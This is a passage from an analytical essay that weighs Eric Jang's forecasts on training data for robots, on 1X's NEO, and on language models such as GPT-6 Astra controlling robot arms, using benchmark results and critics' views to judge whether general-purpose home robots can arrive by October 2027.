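The ratio of the first three is roughly 100:10:1, though any one company's ratio could be very different. Jang names no companies and gives no source for the figures. The research datasets that others describe are much smaller. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) lists egocentric collections of 829 and 1,362 hours, and the largest it mentions is EgoScale.

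If the estimate is right, Jang was right about the millions of hours but wrong about teleoperation. The hours now come mostly from people wearing cameras, who are cheaper and work faster than robots with operators. A company still needs thousands of hours of teleoperation, but it can get them from a few dozen robots instead of a thousand. The few hours in the last row are for polished demonstrations of particular skills, and wouldn't be enough on their own to train a home robot.

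Sharing a mixture also lets laboratories compare models by how well they predict actions in recordings held out of training, since most of the data doesn't depend on the robot. This takes much less work than running thousands of robot trials, though a model that predicts recorded actions well can still drift off course on a real robot.

### A video model that controls a robot

In 2024 Jang advised companies to train their most expensive model to generate all of their data, not just to predict robot actions from video, because such a model would be useful for more tasks later. In January 2026, days before Jang announced the departure, Jang's former AI team at 1X presented a robot policy built this way in *From Video to Action*. The company's earlier world model predicted the results of a policy's actions, while the new one determines the robot's actions.

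It starts from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on web video. The team trained this model further on 900 hours of first-person video and then on 70 hours of data from the NEO robot, almost all of which shows the robot picking things up and putting them down. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model generates a 5-second video of NEO doing the task. A second network predicts the movements that would produce that video, and the robot carries them out. The team trained this second network on 400 hours of robot data, including random movements, so it didn't need demonstrations of the tasks.

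NEO could sometimes do tasks that were missing from its robot data, including two-handed ones. The team ran each of its main test tasks 30 times. NEO never succeeded at pouring cereal or drawing a smiley face. It pulled a tissue from a box 30 percent of the time, and 45 percent when the model generated eight videos and the robot followed the best one. If those figures also come from about 30 attempts each, the improvement could be due to chance.

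The egocentric video seems to have helped with unfamiliar tasks. NEO scrubbed a dish successfully only when the model had trained on both the egocentric video and more detailed captions. On the one familiar task, grabbing a bag of chips, leaving them out made little difference. The testers knew which model they were running, so the comparison could have been more careful.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for housework. The system needs about 12 seconds of computation for 5 seconds of movement, and during those 5 seconds it can't replan if the tissue box slides away. The generated videos also sometimes get depth wrong, so the robot's hand stops short of an object or overshoots it even when the video shows it succeeding.

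### Robot data from the start?

In June 2026, 1X (2026) announced a World Model Lab on the principle that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem", which conflicts with part of Jang's position. The lab, led by Sam Sinha, a video-model researcher from Luma AI, plans to pretrain on web media, egocentric video, simulation, teleoperated robots and NEO's own experience together. The journalist John Koetsier quotes Sinha in *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab* as calling the practice of adding robot data at the end "fundamentally broken".

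The disagreement is mostly about the order of training. Jang's mixture also includes teleoperated data, and both sides want far more human video than robot data. RoboCat offers some support for the lab's position, since a model trained on robot data from scratch beat models given such data only in fine-tuning. Gupta's results also favour mixing. A policy pretrained on robot data succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts in unfamiliar settings, and in 21 of 30 when its training also included video. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence.

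EgoScale supports Jang's view, because just 4 hours of robot data in the second stage had a large effect. So does 1X's January model, which was trained on robot data only after video and which 1X credited in its announcement with showing the way to full autonomy. A proper test would train two models on the same data, one with the robot recordings mixed in throughout and the other with them at the end. Until someone publishes such a test, 1X's commercial position is relevant, because the company has a factory producing robots that can record data and describes data as the only lasting advantage in the field.

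### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks the whole approach leaves out the sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) criticized the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla. Tesla, whose cars had inspired Jang's teleoperation plan, had by then reportedly begun training its humanoid on video from workers wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras.

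Brooks starts from the same history of speech recognition that Jang used in 2021, but draws a different lesson. Before speech reaches a network, software cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits it into frequency bands. Engineers had developed much of this for telephones by finding out what a listener needs to hear. Image recognition and language models also rely on data preparation methods that people designed. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch, which people can't yet record, send or play back. Brooks argues that without one, companies are collecting the wrong data and that collecting more of it won't help.

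His most vivid evidence comes from an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in 7 seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, but she still lit the match. The experiment shows that touch makes handwork much faster and more reliable. It doesn't show that handwork is impossible without touch, although she had learned the skill with all her senses.

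EgoScale is harder to reconcile with Brooks's argument. Its policy used three cameras and the robot's joint positions, and it learned to separate cards and handle a syringe with some success. Its mistakes fit his argument better. Some robots lost their grip on a bottle after removing the cap, and when the team left finger movements out of the pretraining, robots often held tools too weakly. BC-Z's robots, which also relied on vision, mostly failed in the last centimetre before a grasp.

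Going back to teleoperation wouldn't solve this, because operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks prefers devices that record contact as well, such as an MIT glove attached to a robot hand that has touch sensors in its fingers and palm. Other researchers hope to infer touch from video, as in *Ego2Contact* (2026), which uses egocentric recordings.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but expects it to take a long time. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of held about one year of data, and at that rate robots would take 100,000 years to catch up.

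More teleoperated robots would collect data faster. A thousand would need about 440 years to reach Goldberg's target, and 100,000 would need between four and five. Nine million hours of egocentric video is only about 1,000 years' worth, or 1 percent of the target. But the target is based on a comparison with language data and doesn't measure how much data a robot needs. Robots may need less, because models like EgoScale's start from a vision-language model that has already learned from all that text and those images.

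Goldberg also doubted that video could fill the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he thought recovering precise three-dimensional movements from flat images was extremely difficult, and he didn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. EgoScale suggests that the movements don't have to be precise if there are enough of them. Its hand-tracking was noisy, but the robot still improved with every increase in data. Goldberg's objection applies better to web video, which is seldom filmed from where a robot's camera would be. 1X's trouble with depth is the kind of error he had in mind.

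In the meantime, he recommends combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while they do it. Waymo does this with its taxis, and Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, does it with parcel-sorting machines. Over four years Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data, or about 190,000 hours, which is more than twice the top of Jang's range for teleoperation. But all of it comes from handling parcels, and none from household tasks such as making beds or washing dishes. Collecting more of it may also add little, because in the Tsinghua team's experiments extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping.

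## Jang's forecasts for home robots and artificial general intelligence

General-purpose robots should arrive sooner if they need far less robot data than Jang once thought. In September 2026, Jang forecast that the first general-purpose home robots would arrive in October 2027. This is the latest of his several forecasts about robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

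### Will robots and chatbots get there together?

In March 2024 Jang predicted that robotic AGI would arrive at about the same time as AGI without a body, because the teams building them faced the same engineering problems. Both have to record huge amounts of data and retrieve the useful parts, and both need to tell whether a robot can do a task or a chatbot can answer a question correctly. They would also like to predict the results of an action before the system takes it, and they need a way for the system to improve from experience. Jang added that the robot hardware was ready and that the missing methods were already in research papers from the previous ten years.

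Robotics and generative modeling may solve a shared problem at different speeds. Jang says robotics teams had more video than they could process, while teams building generative models couldn't find enough data. Training by trial and error is also far cheaper for software than for real robots.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought AGI had arrived. But two months later, an improved version of Astra failed more than half the time on a set of ordinary tasks with two robot arms.

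AI's lead in mathematics and coding therefore counts against the forecast if "roughly the same time" means within a few months. It counts much less if the phrase allows a gap of a year or two, and Jang was arguing with researchers who thought general-purpose robots were decades away. Astra also links the two fields more closely than Jang's reasons did, because the model that solved the mathematics problems could steer a robot arm.

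### Acting at the speed of a body

In *Ultra Instinct*, from July 2025, Jang sorted decisions by how often an agent makes them. A chatbot that takes half a second to begin its answer can make one or two decisions a second, or 1 to 2 hertz. People in conversation respond to each other at 5 to 10 hertz, and they decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet at about 10 hertz. Fingers adjust even faster when turning a page. Jang wrote that, perhaps by late 2027, any system that can't act intelligently from 0.1 to 50 hertz will seem an "incomplete AGI".

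Jang thought this would be hard because a system has to react quickly while also remembering a long conversation and thinking about what to do. It also has to reduce a huge amount of sensory data to the little that matters. By the estimates Jang cites, human senses deliver about a billion bits a second, of which people consciously perceive about 10. Ten bits can identify one item out of 1,024, so this is equivalent to a language model with a vocabulary of that size reading one word-piece a second. Nobody had a way to compress sensory data that much in real time.

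Large general models still run far below 50 hertz. Williams reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that Astra pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. When Anthropic tested language models on simulated robots, its researchers stopped the simulator between the model's decisions, because the model's slowness alone would otherwise have made many tests fail. The Chinese technology article *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) recounts that when one experimenter let Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 hertz, it lasted five seconds.

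Engineers can partly work around this. A slow model can send 50 movements at once, although it then can't react if a cup slips. It can also leave the movements to a small, fast policy on board the robot. The robot may need one anyway, since Astra is too large to run there and the internet connection can fail. The forecast's outcome may depend on whether the model and the policy count as one system. Jang's wording also changes the 2024 forecast. If AGI has to move as fast as a person, AGI without a body can't come first, and the two arrive together by definition.

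### Two months with a coding agent

By February 2026 Jang had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for two months. It wrote the programs for his version of AlphaGo, suggested hypotheses, ran experiments overnight and had reports ready in the morning. Jang concluded that automated research would soon be normal in productive laboratories, and that the forecasts in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* now seemed "plausible, if not likely". *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. *Situational Awareness* is a series of essays that also forecasts AGI by about 2027.

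It's hard to know how much weight to give this. The phrase could mean anything from a modest chance to better than even, and Jang said that part of the essay was deliberately over-exuberant. Rebuilding AlphaGo is also close to an ideal job for a coding agent. People had already done it, and an agent can tell at once from a Go program's win rate whether a change has helped.

### October 2027

Jang's September 2026 forecast is much more specific. He expects robots to improve as language models did, but perhaps within 12 to 24 months. The first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, and a dozen or more Chinese and American companies would quickly follow. These robots would put things away, fold laundry into a neat pile and do a few party tricks, enough to interest a few thousand enthusiasts. He expects homes to come first because hobbyists will put up with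 a robot that is interesting but not very useful. Businesses would buy far more once the robots became very useful.

Jang bases this partly on the number of people now working on robots. In China, strong companies are trying every combination of body, data source, model design and market. Cheap parts and open models let newcomers start with a robot that already works fairly well. More attempts make it more likely that one succeeds, but these attempts are not fully independent, because many of the companies build on the same open models and, by Jang's account, a similar mixture of data. Jang also sees that shared mixture as a reason for optimism, since every laboratory can benefit from it. If it lacks something that housework requires, though, most of them will run into the same problem.

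Jang also points to general-purpose language models that can control robots. Astra's results are the best new evidence on whether the date is realistic. Jang can't have based the date on them, because he first gave it in a talk in April 2026, five months before OpenAI released the model.

### A language model at the controls

Robocurve, a company that builds tests for robots, tried Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on robot arms. Blanco (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Robots* that Astra did better at basic tasks and cost $0.94 a run, compared with $2.12 for Fable 5.1, but that both models failed at fine precision. According to the start-up investor Y Combinator, Robocurve had already found that an earlier model, Fable 5, sometimes beat specialized open models at simple tasks.

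The figures in 机器之心 follow the same pattern. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide but far apart, at about 76 to 99 percent for the block and 3 to 30 percent for the puzzle piece.

In these demonstrations, Astra takes camera images and outputs where the gripper should go, and a conventional program then calculates the joint angles. Because engineers wrote that last stage, the system falls slightly short of the end-to-end learning that Jang argued for in 2021. But Astra handles the part that Jang thought nobody could write by hand, and arm geometry was always the easiest part.

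A test by the data company Toloka somewhat supports leaving that part to the network. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time at a difficult object-selection task when it worked directly from images, compared with 30 percent for a classical pipeline. When Astra had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time on an easier version of the task. Toloka's own staff set up the classical pipeline, and a more determined engineer might have made it perform better.

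Progress since September has been very fast. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. Astra scored 19.6 percent in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 41.2 percent two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts, the standard error is at most about two points, so chance can't explain the improvement. The new model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had done either before, and all 143 earlier attempts to unfold the T-shirt had failed.

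The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.24 to 0.70, a factor of 2.9. If they kept multiplying by 2.9 every two months, the success rate would pass 90 percent in about five months and 99 percent in a little over nine, just before October 2027. Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, but they show that progress wouldn't have to speed up to meet Jang's date.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) offers a broader measure. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, rates each policy by its odds of beating π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The best policy's rating rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year, and language models now hold the top two places. A ninefold rise in odds would take a policy from winning half of its comparisons to winning 90 percent. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at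 least 80 percent of the time rose less, from 25 to 43 percent. Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Housework combines several abilities that haven't developed evenly. In September, the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra could follow route instructions 92 percent of the time and find objects 82 percent of the time, though with long detours. When the robot had to handle objects as well as move around, Astra and a learned policy together succeeded only 38.7 percent of the time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) concludes that Astra can score near the maximum on many separate benchmarks, given a good set-up and enough time. The remaining difficulties are long tasks, recovery from failure, cost and safety, all of which matter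 for housework.

One of Jang's smaller predictions, that robot tests would become more like the leaderboards for language models, has already come true. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced such a leaderboard. Each model controls a simulated humanoid and gets five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks. It can carry only the notes and code it wrote into the test, which uses ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

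### What NEO can do without help

The home robot closest to Jang's description is 1X's NEO, which Jang helped to build. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that NEO costs $20,000 or $499 a month and that, as of July, it was due in American homes at the end of 2026. It wouldn't be fully autonomous at first, so people would steer it remotely. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) similarly described NEO as on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

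In July, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. Engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or steered them remotely, according to 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, which cites *Wired*. The hands have touch sensors and can control their force, but Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could do everyday chores.

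Production seems to be behind schedule too. In September 2025 the company planned to build thousands of NEOs that year, tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands in 2027, according to Segal (2025), in *1X*. Some early users already had one. But the company probably would not have kept American customers waiting until the end of 2026 if it had built thousands of home robots in 2025.

Replacing the operators with a language model wouldn't yet be cheap. At Robocurve's cost of $0.94 a run, a household that asked for 20 simple actions a day would spend about $560 a month, more than the NEO subscription. At Toloka's cost of about $5 an attempt, it would spend about $3,000 a month.

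NEO also shows that the October 2027 forecast needs a clearer definition. In February 2026 Jang wrote that people could already pre-order "a general purpose home humanoid". If a robot with a remote operator counts, the forecast came true a year early, which can't be what Jang meant. A fair test would be whether at least two companies are selling a robot that tidies up and folds laundry in customers' homes without an operator. NEO doesn't yet pass this test, and its makers and their competitors have ten months left.

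Rodney Brooks expects much slower progress. In his January 2026 *Predictions Scorecard*, he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain pathetic compared to that of human hands until after 2036. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. In 2018, he predicted that nobody would sell, before 2030, even an expensive robot that can get around almost any American home.

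Brooks and Jang could both be right about 2027, since Jang expects the first home robots to be clumsy machines for enthusiasts, but they disagree about what happens next. Brooks made his forecast before Astra. The knot and the T-shirt make ten more years of poor dexterity look less likely, as does Playground's finding that the best policy's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. Brooks's warning about robots falling on people is harder to test with these results, which come from robot arms on tables.

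### Can anyone change the pace?

Jang thinks progress is so steady that "no single agent can really alter the smoothness of the curve", any more than one atom can change the course of a chemical reaction. In his view, progress would continue whether researchers worked all night to finish a paper or closed their laboratory and protested outside OpenAI and Anthropic. As a precedent, Jang points to income per person in the leading economies, which has grown by 1.5 to 2 percent a year for nearly 250 years, with no spike even from smartphones.

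Individuals could have more influence than that record suggests. At 2 percent growth, a five-year delay leaves incomes about 10 percent lower than they would have been. That difference is barely visible on a chart covering 250 years, but five years is a long time for people who have to prepare for a new technology.

The comparison with atoms also depends on atoms being numerous, small and independent. If N equal contributors vary independently, the relative fluctuation in their total shrinks as 1/√N. With 10,000 contributors, it is 1 percent of what it is for one, but with five it is still 45 percent. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so the comparison fits them poorly.

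The recent history of robotics doesn't fit the comparison well, although the field's many companies make it look like a better match. Playground's index rose more than ninefold in three months, mainly because of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At the previous year's pace, it would have risen about 1.2-fold. Others might have built similar models a little later, but these two companies did a great deal to determine when robots improved, and the curve was nearly flat before it rose sharply.

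One company may find it harder to slow progress down than to speed it up. If one of five leading companies delays training its next model by six weeks, and its rivals are about as far along and carry on, the world's most capable model will arrive at almost the same time as it would have without the delay. Jang is probably right about such a short pause. A long pause by a company with a clear lead would matter more, because no one else could yet build the model it had delayed.

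The leading companies could also all pause together. With no rival pressing ahead, a six-week pause could delay progress by close to six weeks. Jang believes that AI's abilities increase with the amount of computation. If so, limiting every company's computation would also slow progress. Companies would have to agree on the limit and trust one another to keep to it, which is difficult, but less so when only a few companies are involved.
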